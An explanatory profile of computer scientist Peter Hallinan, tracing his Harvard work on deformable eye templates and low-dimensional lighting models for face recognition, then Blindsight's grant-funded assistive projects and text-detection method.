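# Peter Hallinan: from face-recognition research at Harvard to responsible AI at Amazon Web Services

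## His career in outline and his first research: finding the features of a face

Peter W. Hallinan is a computer scientist who leads work on responsible AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Responsible AI is the industry's term for work on the fairness, privacy, safety, transparency and reliability of AI systems. He holds A.B., S.M. and Ph.D. degrees from Harvard, according to his TEDAI speaker biography, *Peter Hallinan*, which gives his title as Director Responsible AI. Before Amazon, he built computer vision products for blind and low-vision people at Blindsight, a company that Amazon bought. He has also headed the American Chamber of Commerce in Madagascar and been a consulting professor at Stanford's School of Medicine, both as a volunteer, according to the author note to his company post *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative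 AI*.

Few dates in Hallinan's career are firm, and most come from publications. *Feature extraction from faces using deformable templates*, by Alan Yuille, David Cohen and Hallinan, is the earliest, a Harvard Robotics Laboratory paper for a conference in San Diego in June 1989. A journal version came out in August 1992. ML Anthology's catalogue page *Hallinan, Peter W* also lists a solo conference paper from 1994 on faces under changing light, and a book followed in 1999. The public record does not show when he joined Amazon or took the responsible AI role. He was already leading that work when Amazon signed voluntary AI commitments at the White House, since he mentions in his undated post that the signing took place the week before.

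### Recognising faces around 1990

Face recognition means using a computer to decide whose face an image shows, or whether two images show the same person. The program receives a black-and-white digital photograph only as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point, or pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. A small picture of 128 by 128 pixels holds 16,384 of these numbers, and nothing in them marks where an eye begins. If the head shifts slightly or the lighting changes, many of the numbers change, although the person is the same.

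Researchers had two main ways of coping with this. Some located fixed points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and compared the distances, angles and areas between them. Others compared whole images. *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines*, a set of course slides (Moghaddam, 2001), divides much of the field's history into a "features" period and a later "templates" period. In the slides, a "template" is a stored picture of a face or part of one. The deformable template of Hallinan and his colleagues is an adjustable drawing, and their work belongs with the feature-measuring approach.

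Both approaches had weaknesses. A program that compares pictures doesn't have to find the corners of the eyes, but a stored picture has a fixed size and a rigid shape, and a change of lighting can spoil the match. Measurement reduces a face to a few numbers, but the program must first find the features, and around 1990 it often couldn't. *Face Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement Applications* (Wilson, Barnes and colleagues, 1994), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes face recognition research as largely dormant through the 1980s and growing fast from the early 1990s. Most of the methods it covered had been tested on fewer than 100 images.

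### A drawing of an eye with eleven adjustable numbers

Finding an eye by looking for edges, the places where brightness changes sharply, is difficult because contrast around facial features can be low and fragments of edge are hard to assemble into a sensible whole (Hjelmås and Low, *Face Detection*, 2001). A technique from 1987, the "snake", helped somewhat. A snake is a flexible curve that the program places near an object and then shrinks or expands to fit nearby edges. But it can fit the outline of almost anything, and part of it often sticks to the wrong edge.

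Yuille, Cohen and Hallinan's remedy was to build in what everyone knows about the look of an eye. A deformable template is a simple adjustable drawing of a feature, which a program moves and reshapes until it fits the image. Their eye consists of a circle for the iris, two parabolas for the lids, and two points marking the whites on either side. Serçe (2003), in *Facial Feature Extraction Using Deformable Templates*, a master's thesis, sets out the eleven numbers that fix the drawing:

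- the centre of the whole eye (two coordinates) and the centre of the iris (two more);
- the radius of the iris, r;
- half the width of the eye, b;
- the height of the upper lid above the centre line, a, and the depth of the lower lid below it, c;
- the tilt of the eye;
- the positions of the two points in the whites, p₁ and p₂, measured along the eye from its centre.

For an eye without tilt, the upper lid at a horizontal distance x from the centre is a − (a/b²)x² above the centre line, and the lower lid is c − (c/b²)x² below it. Both expressions equal zero at x = b and x = −b, so the lids always meet at the corners, however the program stretches them. The iris has its own centre so that the circle can move sideways within the lids when someone looks left or right.

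### Scoring the fit

The program first makes three maps from the photograph. One has high values at edges, one at "valleys" (dark spots in lighter surroundings) and one at "peaks" (bright spots in darker surroundings). It then blurs the maps, which spreads each spot outwards, so that a template a few pixels off target still overlaps the blurred area around the right spot.

What decides the fit is an energy function, a formula that scores how badly a template fits an image. The program searches for the lowest score. For the eye, the energy is a sum:

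E = E(valley) + E(edge) + E(peak) + E(brightness) + E(prior)

The valley term is −c₁ times the average valley strength inside the iris circle, so it falls as more of the circle lies over a dark area. The edge term is the sum of −c₂ times the average edge strength along the circle and −c₃ times the average along the lids. The peak term is −c₆ times the sum of the peak map's values at the two points in the whites. The brightness term uses the original photograph and falls as the iris region gets darker and the whites get brighter. The researchers set the weights, the c's, by hand. Because the valley, edge and brightness terms use averages, enlarging the template does not by itself improve the fit.

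The prior term depends on the drawing alone and penalises odd proportions. In Serçe's version, it is zero when the iris sits at the centre of the eye, the half-width b is twice the iris radius r and twice the upper lid's height, the upper lid is twice as high as the lower lid is deep, and the two white points lie a distance r + b apart. An iris of radius 4 pixels would go with an eye 16 pixels wide, with an upper lid 4 pixels high and a lower lid 2 pixels deep. The penalty for each departure from these proportions grows with its square. For example, one part of the term is (k₃/2)(b − 2r)², where k₃ is another weight, so a half-width 2 pixels too large adds four times as much as one 1 pixel too large. Hjelmås and Low give a shorter version that leaves out the lid heights.

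"Prior" is a term from statistics, and the whole scheme can be read in terms of probability. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a particular eye given the image is proportional to the probability that such an eye would produce that image, multiplied by the probability of meeting such an eye at all. If the probability for energy E is e^(−βE)/Z, with β and Z constant, then multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding energies, and the template with the lowest energy is the most probable eye.

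### Downhill, in stages

The search uses steepest descent. The program works out how a small change in each of the eleven numbers would affect the energy, shifts them all in the direction that lowers the energy fastest, and repeats. If g stands for the eleven numbers, the rule is dg/dt = −∇E.

The order in which the weights are applied matters as much as the formula. Yuille and his colleagues started the template below the eye and switched the weights on and off in six stages. In the first stage only the valley weight c₁ is on, and the centre of the whole template coincides with the centre of the circle, so the dark iris pulls the whole template towards it. Then c₂ and the weight on the iris's darkness are switched on to settle the circle's position and size. After that, an extra "inertia" term penalises further changes to the iris, so the lids have to adapt to it and can't pull it away.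 The peaks rotate the template to the correct tilt, and brightness helps with the fine tuning.

An invented example shows why the stages help. Suppose the iris is a dark disc of radius 4 pixels, with valley strength 1 inside it and 0 outside, and let c₁ = 10. The template's circle has radius 3 pixels and starts with its centre 4 pixels from the centre of the iris. About 42 per cent of the circle lies over the disc, so the valley energy is −4.2. Moving the circle 2 pixels closer raises the overlap to about 83 per cent and lowers the energy to −8.3. Once the circle lies wholly inside the disc, the valley energy is −10, whatever the circle's size or position.

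Setting c₂ to 5 adds the edge term. This example assumes that the average edge strength is 1 along the true border of the iris and, because of the blur, 0.2 along a circle one pixel inside or outside it. With the circle centred on the iris, the sums are as follows.

| Radius of circle | Valley energy | Edge energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | −10 | −1 | −11 |
| 4 pixels | −10 | −5 | −15 |
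| 5 pixels | −6.4 | −1 | −7.4 |

The circle of radius 4 has the lowest total, and it is the right one. The valley was used to locate the iris, and its size came from the edge.

When the search ends, the final parameter values also describe the eye. This appealed to anyone who wanted to compare faces by measurement, because the same fit gives the eye's position, width, tilt and lid height.

### What the tests showed

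Yuille and colleagues demonstrated templates that found eyes and mouths in real images. The two later reviews, by Wilson and colleagues and by Hjelmås and Low, don't give a success rate for these templates, so the demonstration is better evidence that the method can work than of how often it works.

Both reviews report that the template's starting position was critical. When it began above the eyebrow, Wilson and colleagues write, the program failed to distinguish the eyebrow from the eye. The likely reason is that the program responds only to darkness in the first stage of the search, and an eyebrow is also darker than the skin around it. Steepest descent only goes downhill, so a template that has slid into the wrong dip cannot climb out to reach a deeper one.

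It was also slow, taking 5 to 10 minutes per fit on a SUN 4, a workstation of the period, even from a good starting point. Hjelmås and Low saw the hand-set weights as a further weakness, because weights that suit one set of pictures are hard to apply to another. Other groups worked on these faults. Shackleton and Welsh added parameters and a term for the whites of the eyes, and reported good fits on 84 per cent of 63 eyes. Chow and colleagues found the iris first with a separate circle detector, then fitted a simpler template, which cut the running time by a factor of up to about 16.

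Wilson and colleagues thought templates were a logical way to extract features, but faster computers would not have resolved one of their objections. No real eyelid is a parabola, so the program has to tolerate some mismatch between the template and the photograph. That tolerance tends to average out the small differences between faces, which hardly matters for finding an eye but matters a good deal for telling whose eye it is.

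The journal version, *Feature extraction from faces using deformable templates* (1992), by Yuille, Hallinan and Cohen, kept the method and also showed that the templates could track features. Hallinan had moved up to second author. The article became widely known in its field, and its publisher's page listed 813 citations by 2024.

### Hallinan's own eye detector

The abstracts of the joint papers don't credit any part of the work to one author, but an eye detector was Hallinan's alone. Wilson and colleagues describe it at some length, and it is almost certainly the subject of his 1991 conference paper "Recognizing human eyes", which the journal article cites.

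Hallinan began with an idealised eye made of two regions, iris and white, each of uniform brightness. Real eyes also have specks in the white and bright spots in the iris, which he treated as noise. He handled this noise by trimming, which means sorting the pixel values and discarding a share of the extremes before averaging the rest. In an invented example, an iris has nine pixels with brightness 30 and one, a reflection, with brightness 250. The plain average is 52, but without the highest and lowest values it is 30, the brightness of the iris apart from the reflection.

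The detector also partly solved the problem of where to start. It first searched for dark blobs with lighter surroundings, then fitted an eye template around each candidate. The fitting went from coarse to fine, starting with the dark centre, then the edge of the iris, the direction of the white region, its size, and finally its outer edges. The detector then accepted or rejected the result based on the quality of the fit. The preferred proportions were also better supported, because Hallinan fitted the template by hand to a training set of eyes and took the usual range of shapes from those measurements.

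His tests used only frontal faces. One set held 25 images, another held 107 eyes, and a third consisted of places that a program might easily mistake for an eye. The search for dark blobs raised as many as 60 false alarms on the first set, 30 on the second and 110 on the third, which the later steps had to remove. Trimming improved the hit rate, and the best he reported was 80 per cent.

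## How he modelled the effect of lighting on faces

The fit of the eye templates depended on dark spots, bright spots and edges, all of which can shift when a lamp moves. Hallinan next modelled the lighting itself. His *A Low-Dimensional Representation of Human Faces for Arbitrary Lighting Conditions* (1994), a five-page conference paper, starts from the premise that lighting causes most of the variation between pictures of the same object from the same viewpoint. Ramamoorthi (2002), in *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability*, cites experiments by Moses, Adini and Ullman in which changes in lighting altered pictures of a face more than a change of person did. Edge maps, which many had hoped lighting would not affect, changed too.

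Hallinan found that five or six numbers are enough to capture most of the effect of lighting on a picture of a face. A full description of the light would need infinitely many, because light can reach a face from any direction and at any strength, from one lamp or from the whole sky.

### From photographs to a few patterns

Hallinan photographed a face in a fixed pose with a floodlight in many positions, then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the images. PCA finds the few patterns that best reproduce a set of images when added together in different amounts. Each pattern has one number per pixel, like an image, so it is called an "eigenimage".

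In the calculation, each photograph is a long column of pixel values. Side by side, the columns form a table Q, with a row for every pixel and a column for every lamp position. Multiplying Q by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) gives a square table, T = QQᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels brightens and darkens together. The eigenimages are the eigenvectors of T, the patterns that T only scales when it multiplies them. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, measures how much of the pictures' total squared brightness the pattern accounts for. Researchers often subtract the average picture first, so that the eigenvalue measures variation around that average.

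For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, T would have about 268 million entries. But because there are far fewer photographs than pixels, a program can get the same patterns from a smaller table, which is 66 by 66 for 66 photographs.

The last step is to keep the few eigenimages with the largest eigenvalues and drop the rest. Any image I of the face is then approximately a weighted sum,

I ≈ Σ cᵢeᵢ

where the e's are the eigenimages and the c's are coefficients, the amounts of each. To find a coefficient, the program multiplies the image by the eigenimage pixel by pixel and adds up the results.

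Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, with brightness values (9, 7, 3, 1), and PCA has produced two patterns, an even one, (½, ½, ½, ½), and one that is positive on the left and negative on the right, (½, ½, −½, −½). The first coefficient is (9 + 7 + 3 + 1)/2 = 10, and the second is (9 + 7 − 3 − 1)/2 = 6. Adding 10 times the first pattern to 6 times the second gives (8, 8, 2, 2). The squares of the pixel values add up to 81 + 49 + 9 + 1 = 140 in the original and 64 + 64 + 4 + 4 = 136 in the reconstruction, so the two coefficients account for about 97 per cent of the original total.

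The same sum can be used to synthesise a face or to estimate the lighting in a picture. Coefficients chosen for a given lamp position produce the face under that light. For example, 10 and −6 produce (2, 2, 8, 8), the same face lit from the right. Calculating a picture's coefficients gives an estimate of its lighting. A second coefficient of 6 means the lamp is on the left, and a value near zero means the light is even.

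The same model works for combinations of lamps, because a photograph with two lamps on is the sum of the photographs with each lamp on alone, as long as the camera records brightness in proportion to the light it receives. In the example, the left-lit and right-lit faces add up to (10, 10, 10, 10), and their coefficients add up to 20 and 0.

Hallinan didn't need to make assumptions about the geometry or reflectance of the surface, because the photographs already include shadows and highlights, and light from different sources adds up whatever it falls on. However, the patterns hold for only one viewpoint. He described the model as easy to extend to other viewpoints or objects, but each one needs a new set of photographs.

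### How many patterns a face needs

Theory at the time offered a cleaner number, three, for a simpler kind of object. A Lambertian surface is an ideal matte surface, which looks equally bright from every viewing direction. Its brightness at a point is

brightness = l × ρ × max(cos θ, 0)

where l is the strength of the light, ρ (the albedo) is the fraction of light that the surface reflects, and θ is the angle between the light and the direction in which the surface faces. A patch that faces the lamp gets the full effect, a patch turned 60 degrees away gets half, and a patch turned more than 90 degrees away is in shadow.

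If no part of the object is in shadow, the "max" has no effect. The brightness is then a sum of three products, one for each dimension of space, and every image of the object is a mixture of the same three pictures. This does not hold for faces, because skin is slightly shiny, one side of the head faces away from a side lamp, and the nose casts a shadow on the cheek.

Hallinan's experiment showed that five or six patterns are enough to model images of a face under different lighting accurately, as Basri and Jacobs report in *Illumination Modeling for Face Recognition*. In 1995 Russell Epstein, Hallinan and Yuille repeated the analysis on a range of objects in "5±2 Eigenimages Suffice" and found that between three and seven patterns were enough. For a basketball, three patterns reproduced 94.4 per cent of the images, five about 98 per cent and seven 99.1 per cent. For a face, the figures were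 90.2, about 94 and 95.3 per cent.

The percentages are lower for the face than for the ball, and going from five patterns to seven raises the face's only slightly. A likely reason is that a ball, being convex, can't cast a shadow on itself as a face can. The percentages also don't directly measure recognition. A cheek covers many more pixels than the corner of an eye, so a reconstruction can match most of the brightness in an image and still blur the details that distinguish two people.

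### Why so few are enough

In 1996, Peter Belhumeur and David Kriegman proved that no small set of patterns can exactly reproduce the images of even a plain matte sphere once shadows are included. In their simulations, though, a small set came close, as it had in Hallinan's experiments. Nobody explained why a small set came so close until several years later.

Basri and Jacobs found half of the explanation, as did Ramamoorthi and Pat Hanrahan independently. Both pairs used spherical harmonics, a family of patterns on a sphere. The first pattern is uniform, the next three are bright on one side and dark on the other, and the rest get progressively finer. Any distribution of light around an object is a sum of these patterns, much as any sound is a sum of pure tones. But a point on a matte surface collects light from the half of the surroundings that it faces, which averages the fine patterns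 away. The uniform pattern carries 37.5 per cent of the energy in the surface's response, the three one-sided patterns 50 per cent, and the next five nearly 12 per cent. The rest carry less than 1 per cent, so nine patterns are enough for any lighting.

That was still more than the five that Hallinan and Epstein had measured. Ramamoorthi traced the difference to the fact that the camera records only the surfaces facing it. The nine patterns are independent over a whole sphere but overlap over the visible half. For example, the even glow and the pattern that brightens towards the camera look fairly similar from the front. Ramamoorthi put these overlaps into a nine-by-nine table and calculated the principal components from it, without taking any photographs. The components came out in the order that Hallinan had observed.

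| Hallinan's name for the pattern | Share of variation, as Ramamoorthi calculated it |
|---|---|
| Frontal lighting | 42% |
| Side lighting | 33% |
| Lighting from above or below | 16% |
| Extreme side lighting | 3.5% |
| Lighting from a corner | 2.1% |

Hallinan had also noticed that the patterns fall into two groups, the first two and the next three, and that patterns within a group may swap places from one face to another. The calculated shares mostly agree with this. The fourth and fifth shares are close enough for those patterns to swap, but the third pattern should keep its place, and Ramamoorthi thought the measured data supported this.

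The totals match less closely than the order. For a face, Ramamoorthi's theory gives 91 per cent for three patterns and 97 per cent for five, while Epstein, Hallinan and Yuille had measured 90 and 94. The theory ignores the cast shadows and shine found on real faces.

Ramamoorthi corrected Hallinan on one point. All the patterns except the first contain negative values, and light can't be negative, so the pattern labelled "side lighting" can't be a picture of a face lit from the side. The labels are useful only as descriptions of what each pattern changes.

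Hallinan's model leaves out the shape of the face, but pictures taken under different lights contain information about shape. In *Determining Generative Models of Objects Under Varying Illumination*, Yuille, Snow, Epstein and colleagues (1999) tried to recover both the shape and the albedo of an object from such pictures, without knowing where the lights were. Even given that the parts of the surface must fit together, one ambiguity remains, because a flattened version of the object gives the same images under suitably altered lights. Resolving this ambiguity requires extra assumptions, and knowing the object's class can help.

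### Adding shape to light

A lighting model for a single face doesn't work for a new face, or for the same face when the mouth opens. In his Harvard doctoral thesis, *A Deformable Model for Face Recognition Under Arbitrary Lighting Conditions* (1995), Hallinan combined the eigenimages with the idea behind the eye templates. He deformed an entire picture of a face, whereas the earlier template was a drawing of one feature.

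The mathematician David Mumford gives the formula in *The Statistical Description of Visual Signals* (1995). A warp φ matches every point (x, y) of the template face to a point in the new photograph, smoothly and without tearing. The program then looks for the warp and the lighting coefficients that together give the lowest energy:

E = C₁ ∬ (I(φ(x, y)) − Σ cₖJₖ(x, y))² dx dy + C₂ × (distortion of φ)

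The J's are the eigenimages of the template face. The first term measures how much the photograph, aligned by the warp, differs from the template under the lighting that matches it best. The second term grows as the warp stretches or shears the face, and the constants C₁ and C₂ set the balance between the two. As with the eye template, the lowest energy corresponds to the most probable interpretation of the image. In one of Mumford's illustrations, the person's mouth is open, and arrows show the warp stretching the template around it.

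The four-pixel picture shows why the model needs both parts. Suppose the template, lit from the left, is (8, 8, 2, 2), and the new photograph is (8, 8, 8, 2) because this face is a little wider. Using lighting alone, the best mixture of the two patterns is (8, 8, 5, 5), which leaves a squared error of 18 and gives a wrong estimate of the lighting. A warp that moves the boundary between light and dark by one pixel removes the error but introduces some distortion.

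Others at Harvard also worked on this. From 1994 the National Science Foundation funded Yuille with a $140,000 grant to develop a face model in two parts, one for geometry and one for lighting and albedo. Mumford said that Cootes, Lanitis and Taylor had developed a quite similar model.

The fullest published account is *Two- and Three-Dimensional Patterns of the Face* (1999), a book of about 270 pages that Hallinan wrote with Gaile Gordon, Yuille, Peter Giblin and Mumford. It grew out of the Harvard Robotics Laboratory's work in the early 1990s. The book covers changes in illumination, then changes in geometry, then recognition from photographs. Later chapters cover three-dimensional shape, using ridges and other curves on the face's surface and "range images", which record distance rather than brightness.

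In the chapter on recognition, Hallinan and his co-authors set out to show that shading, a warp of the whole face and smaller local warps are each necessary, and that together they are enough to recognise faces under a wide range of lighting. They claimed only that their search for the lowest energy was good enough when it started from a suitable position, not that it was the best method. The eye templates had also needed a good starting position.

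### What others did with his photographs

Other researchers used Hallinan's pictures without adopting his model. His collection varied the light systematically, unlike many standard collections of face images. Each person held still while one dominant lamp lit the face, and the lamp's direction changed in steps of 15 degrees. Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman (1997) used 330 of these images, 66 for each of five people, in *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* and thanked Hallinan for providing them.

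The 1996 conference version mentions a database of 500 images in one place and a subset of 225 in another. But it lists the same five groups as the journal article, with 30, 45, 65, 85 and 105 images, which total 330. The first four groups total 225.

Hallinan applied PCA to pictures of one face under many lights to describe the lighting. The Eigenface method also uses PCA, but applies it to pictures of many people to tell them apart, comparing faces by their coefficients. If the lighting varies, the strongest patterns PCA finds mostly describe the lighting, so two people lit from the left may have more similar coefficients than one person lit from the left and then from the right.

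Fisherfaces use the names attached to the training pictures to avoid this. The method looks for patterns w that maximise the ratio

(wᵀS_B w) / (wᵀS_W w)

where S_B measures how far the average pictures of different people lie apart, and S_W how much the pictures of each single person vary. A pattern that responds strongly to light makes the bottom of the fraction large, so it scores badly. Since there are many more pixels than pictures, the method first shortens each image with PCA. For 30 training pictures of five people, that leaves 25 numbers, which the Fisher step then cuts to four.

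The comparison also included correlation, which finds the most similar stored picture, and a "Linear Subspace" method, which gives each person three lighting patterns of their own and picks the person whose patterns best reproduce the new image. Belhumeur and colleagues describe the second method as a special case of the one in Hallinan's thesis. The table gives the error rates for 65 pictures with the lamp 45 degrees off the camera's axis.

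| Method | Trained on lamps within 15° | Trained on lamps within 15° and at 75° |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenfaces, 10 patterns | 41.5% | 33.9% |
| Eigenfaces, 10 patterns after dropping the first three | 27.7% | 20.0% |
| Correlation | 33.9% | 21.5% |
| Linear Subspace | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Fisherfaces | 4.6% | 0.0% |

With the lamp within 15 degrees of the camera, no method made a mistake. At 45 degrees, Eigenfaces trained on near-frontal light got 27 of the 65 pictures wrong, and dropping the first three patterns, which mostly capture lighting, reduced that to 18. The difference in accuracy between the two best methods, Fisherfaces and Linear Subspace, is much less certain. Fisherfaces made three mistakes and Linear Subspace six in this test, which was the harder of the two, but in the other test, with the lamp at 60 degrees, Fisherfaces made one and Linear Subspace none. Fisherfaces had a clearer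 advantage in speed and storage, since Linear Subspace took three times as long and needed more than three times the space.

A second set of pictures, from Yale, showed 16 people with different expressions, some wearing glasses. On closely cropped faces, the error rate was 7.3 per cent for Fisherfaces, 21.6 per cent for Linear Subspace and 24.4 per cent for Eigenfaces. Hallinan's warp was meant to handle changing expressions, but Belhumeur and colleagues tested only the simplified version without the warp.

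Five people is a very small sample, and Belhumeur and colleagues made no claim about larger databases. The people in Hallinan's pictures also held their heads still and were lit by a single dominant lamp. *Sparsity and Robustness in Face Recognition* (2011) counts Hallinan's 1994 paper among the early evidence for such models, and lists highlights, cast shadows, changes of pose and poor alignment as conditions that make them fail. Alignment is particularly difficult because a program has to find the face before it can analyse the light on it, and Belhumeur and colleagues expected the face detectors of the time to fail under the most extreme lighting.

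Later researchers dealt with pose by going back to three-dimensional shape. *From Few to Many* reconstructs the shape and albedo of a face from a few pictures, renders it in many poses, and calculates a separate set of lighting patterns for each pose. More recently, *Local Sliced-Wasserstein Feature Sets for Illumination-invariant Face Recognition* (2022) divides the image into patches instead of using patterns for the whole face, and treats a change of light as a scaling and shift of the brightness gradients in each patch.

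## Blindsight: computer vision for blind people

By 2011 Hallinan was working at the Blindsight Corporation, a small company in Berkeley, California. He had done research on faces at Harvard, but his work at Blindsight was mostly on ways to find text in a photograph and read it aloud to people who couldn't see it.

The company dates from 1996. *Blindsight Corporation*, a profile on a website that tracks research grants to small businesses, describes it as having one to four employees, revenue below half a million dollars and no venture capital. The profile lists Hallinan as one of three key people, with John Brabyn and the president, Mark Nitzberg. Nitzberg also had a Harvard doctorate. He later became the founding executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference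 on AI.

### Five projects on federal grants

Blindsight relied heavily on SBIR grants, which are US federal research grants for small businesses. A Phase I grant pays for testing whether an idea is feasible, and a Phase II grant pays for developing it. The company's five most recent projects brought in about $6.8 million, all from the National Institutes of Health.

| Project | What it was meant to do | Total award |
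|---|---|---|
| Sign Finder | Find signs and read them aloud | $1,481,190 |
| Smart Telescope | Enlarge and follow distant text and faces | $1,657,678 |
| Sight on Call | Connect the user to a sighted operator | $1,180,147 |
| Handsight | Answer questions about a photo automatically | $1,915,275 |
| Assistance Phone | Connect an older person to a trained operator | $597,505 |

The first two were special devices. The oldest of the five, described in the grant record *Sign Finder*, began in 2000 and aimed only to read signs with lettering in one colour on a background of another. By Phase II, Blindsight was planning a camera worn round the neck like a pendant. The wearer would choose a setting, such as city street or supermarket, and hear only the signs relevant to it. The company planned a $1,500 version using ordinary computers and cameras, and a $750 version with its own hardware.

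The Smart Telescope was for people with some remaining sight. With an ordinary telescope, the user has to search the scene for a target. According to *A Smart Telescope for Low Vision*, Blindsight's device would find likely targets itself, sharpen them using knowledge of what such objects look like, and follow them as the user moved.

The next two projects used mobile phones. In *Sight on Call*, the user would talk to a sighted operator while the phone sent pictures and its location. The operator could help the user find a bus stop or pay a bill. Blindsight estimated the cost at under $1 a minute with paid operators, or $30 a month for unlimited use with volunteers. To pass Blindsight's test, the prototype had to let users finish a range of tasks within strict time limits, and most users had to find it significantly better than the alternatives.

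Handsight was meant to work without the operator. According to the grant abstract, *Handsight*, the user would point the phone in roughly the right direction and press one button. The phone would send the picture and location to Blindsight's computers, which would reply within seconds. The service would help users tell medicines apart, find a shop's entrance or learn when the next bus was due. Because the software ran on the company's computers, Blindsight could improve it without users having to buy new phones. The US Department of Education had paid for Phase I, and Phase II ran from April 2010 to August 2013, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

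These descriptions come largely from grant applications, so they show what Blindsight intended to build and not how well it worked.

### The Assistance Phone

Hallinan was the principal investigator, or lead researcher on the grant, for the Assistance Phone. Nitzberg was the principal investigator for Sign Finder and the Smart Telescope, and Brabyn for Sight on Call.

The phone was for adults aged 65 and over, whether or not they had trouble seeing. The United States had about 38 million of them in 2008. The proposal, *A Remote Assistance Phone For Active Aging*, cites a 2005 estimate that 16 per cent of older people, and 29 per cent of those over 80, needed some kind of assistance. Care at home was expensive, and Blindsight hoped to provide some of the same help remotely for $30 to $100 a month.

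Trained operators would help with what care workers call "instrumental activities of daily living", the practical tasks a person must manage to live independently. Examples in the proposal include taking medication, shopping, controlling a thermostat or dishwasher, and planning a walk that avoids the risk of a fall. The service would use a system similar to Sight on Call's, which suggests that the operator would see pictures from the phone and know where its owner was.

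The phone had to be easier to use than the simplest mobile phone and technically more capable than any phone on sale. Simple phones lacked the technology for remote help. Smartphones also lacked some of the necessary parts, and their intricate controls were a problem for people with the mix of impairments that comes with normal ageing.

Phase I ran from 15 March to 30 November 2011 and had two aims. The first was to design and test the phone's shape and controls, with help from a panel of experts, a focus group of users and a design firm. The second was to choose certain components and prove that they worked. One of these was inertial navigation, which uses motion sensors to work out how far and in which direction someone has moved. It can help where satellite signals are weak, such as inside a large shop.

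The Phase I grant was $597,505, much more than Blindsight had received for the first phases of Sign Finder ($100,000) and Sight on Call ($97,796). Blindsight did not plan to build prototype phones until Phase II. It would field-test them with a large sample of older people, then run pilots with government agencies or health organisations such as Kaiser.

No public source gives a result for Phase I, and the project probably did not continue to Phase II. The Phase II fields in the grant record are blank, but that is weak evidence because the record was last edited in August 2011, before Phase I was due to end. The company profile from January 2014 is stronger evidence, since it still lists the project at Phase I with the same total award.

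### How the software found text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of printed text into text that a computer can read aloud or edit. It works best on clean black-and-white documents. A photograph of a street contains bricks, branches and railings as well as text, so a program needs to find the text before OCR can read it.

*System and method for detecting text in real-world color images* (Yuille, Chen and colleagues, 2010; US patent 7,817,855) describes Blindsight's method. Nitzberg and Alan Yuille, Hallinan's Harvard co-author, are among the five inventors, but Hallinan is not.

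The program first divides the photograph into rectangles of many sizes and runs each through a "cascade", a series of increasingly demanding layers of tests. The patent's main example has seven layers, with 1, 1, 5, 10, 22, 30 and 30 tests. The program drops a rectangle once it fails a layer.

The first test compares three parts of the rectangle: strips along the top and bottom, each one-eighth of the height, and the band between them. In each part, the program measures how sharply brightness changes from left to right, as it does at vertical edges. If the rectangle frames a line of print, the strokes of the letters give the middle band many strong edges, while the strips above and below have few. A brick wall produces similar measurements in all three parts.

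This ordering greatly reduces the number of tests. Suppose a photograph yields 10,000 rectangles and each of the first two layers rejects 80 per cent of those that reach it. The program runs 10,000 tests in the first layer and 2,000 in the second, which leaves 400 rectangles for the other 97 tests. The total is at most 50,800 tests, compared with 990,000 if every rectangle went through all 99.

Within a layer, each test has a weight, and a rectangle passes the layer if the tests it passes add up to more than half the total weight. The third layer's weights are 3.87, 2.05, 1.95, 1.54 and 1.07, so a rectangle needs more than about 5.24. If it passes the first two tests, it already has 5.92, and the program can skip the other three. If it fails both, the other three can add only 4.56, so the program can reject it immediately.

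Yuille had set the weights of the eye template by hand. Here, a learning algorithm called AdaBoost could choose the tests and their weights from example images in which people had marked the text. One version used at least 100 of these images. With new examples, the same program could learn to work with a new camera or a new kind of scene.

After the cascade, the program merges overlapping rectangles and looks for the letters themselves. Around each pixel it examines a neighbourhood just large enough to contain a clear variation in brightness, and calculates two thresholds:

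T(light) = μ + kσ and T(dark) = μ − kσ

where μ is the neighbourhood's average brightness, σ measures its spread and k is a constant. If μ is 120, σ is 40 and k is 1, pixels above 160 may belong to light letters and pixels below 80 to dark ones. The program sets the rest aside as background. Because the thresholds depend on the surroundings, a shadow across half a sign need not hide the letters in it.

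Neighbouring pixels of the same type form patches, and the program discards those whose size or proportions don't suit a letter. It then groups the rest into lines of text, using a measure of how far apart two patches are:

distance = (|x₁ − x₂| + 0.7|y₁ − y₂| + 0.3|h₁ − h₂|)/s + 0.01|l₁ − l₂| + 0.05c

Here x and y are the coordinates of a patch's centre, h is its height, l is its brightness, c is the difference in colour between two patches, and s is the expected height of a letter. A patch with no neighbour within a distance of 2.2 is rejected as stray. For letters 20 pixels high, two patches of the same height, brightness and colour that lie 18 pixels apart on a line have a distance of 0.9, so they belong together. At 60 pixels apart, their distance is 3, which is too far for a direct link.

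The program can also restore a letter it discarded too early if the letter's height, position and colour fit a line of text it has found. OCR then reads the result, which is also a last check, because a patch of leaves mistaken for text is unlikely to produce recognisable characters. Yuille and colleagues describe the method as fast and accurate, but the patent contains no error rates.

### Text Detective and the problem of aiming

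Blindsight's iPhone app, Text Detective, came out in July 2012. It cost $1.99 in the US store, as Hansen (2012) reported on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. The store description, which 148Apps reproduces, mentions post, menus, product packages and medicine labels. It also acknowledges the Sign Finder and Handsight grants and cites the text-detection patent. No source credits Hallinan with the app, although he may have contributed to it.

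The app was more modest than either of those projects. It worked best on clean, crisp print at about a forearm's length, whereas Sign Finder was meant for street signs. It ran entirely on the phone, without Handsight's remote computers, so people could use it on a plane.

Because blind users can't see on the screen whether a page is in the picture, Text Detective had them use the edge of the paper as a guide. The user held the phone sideways with its home button against the edge of the page, then raised it about a forearm's length and started the scan. Ramos (2012), in *New OCR app for the blind now available!*, explained to other AppleVis users that the app said "scanning", and then "evaluating" if it had found text. One of them asked whether the app would tell her when the phone was aligned, so that she wouldn't "look funny" waving it back and forth. Ramos could only point her to the app's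 tips and tutorial. Ramos added that if no readable text came out, the page might be upside down, or the phone too close or too far away.

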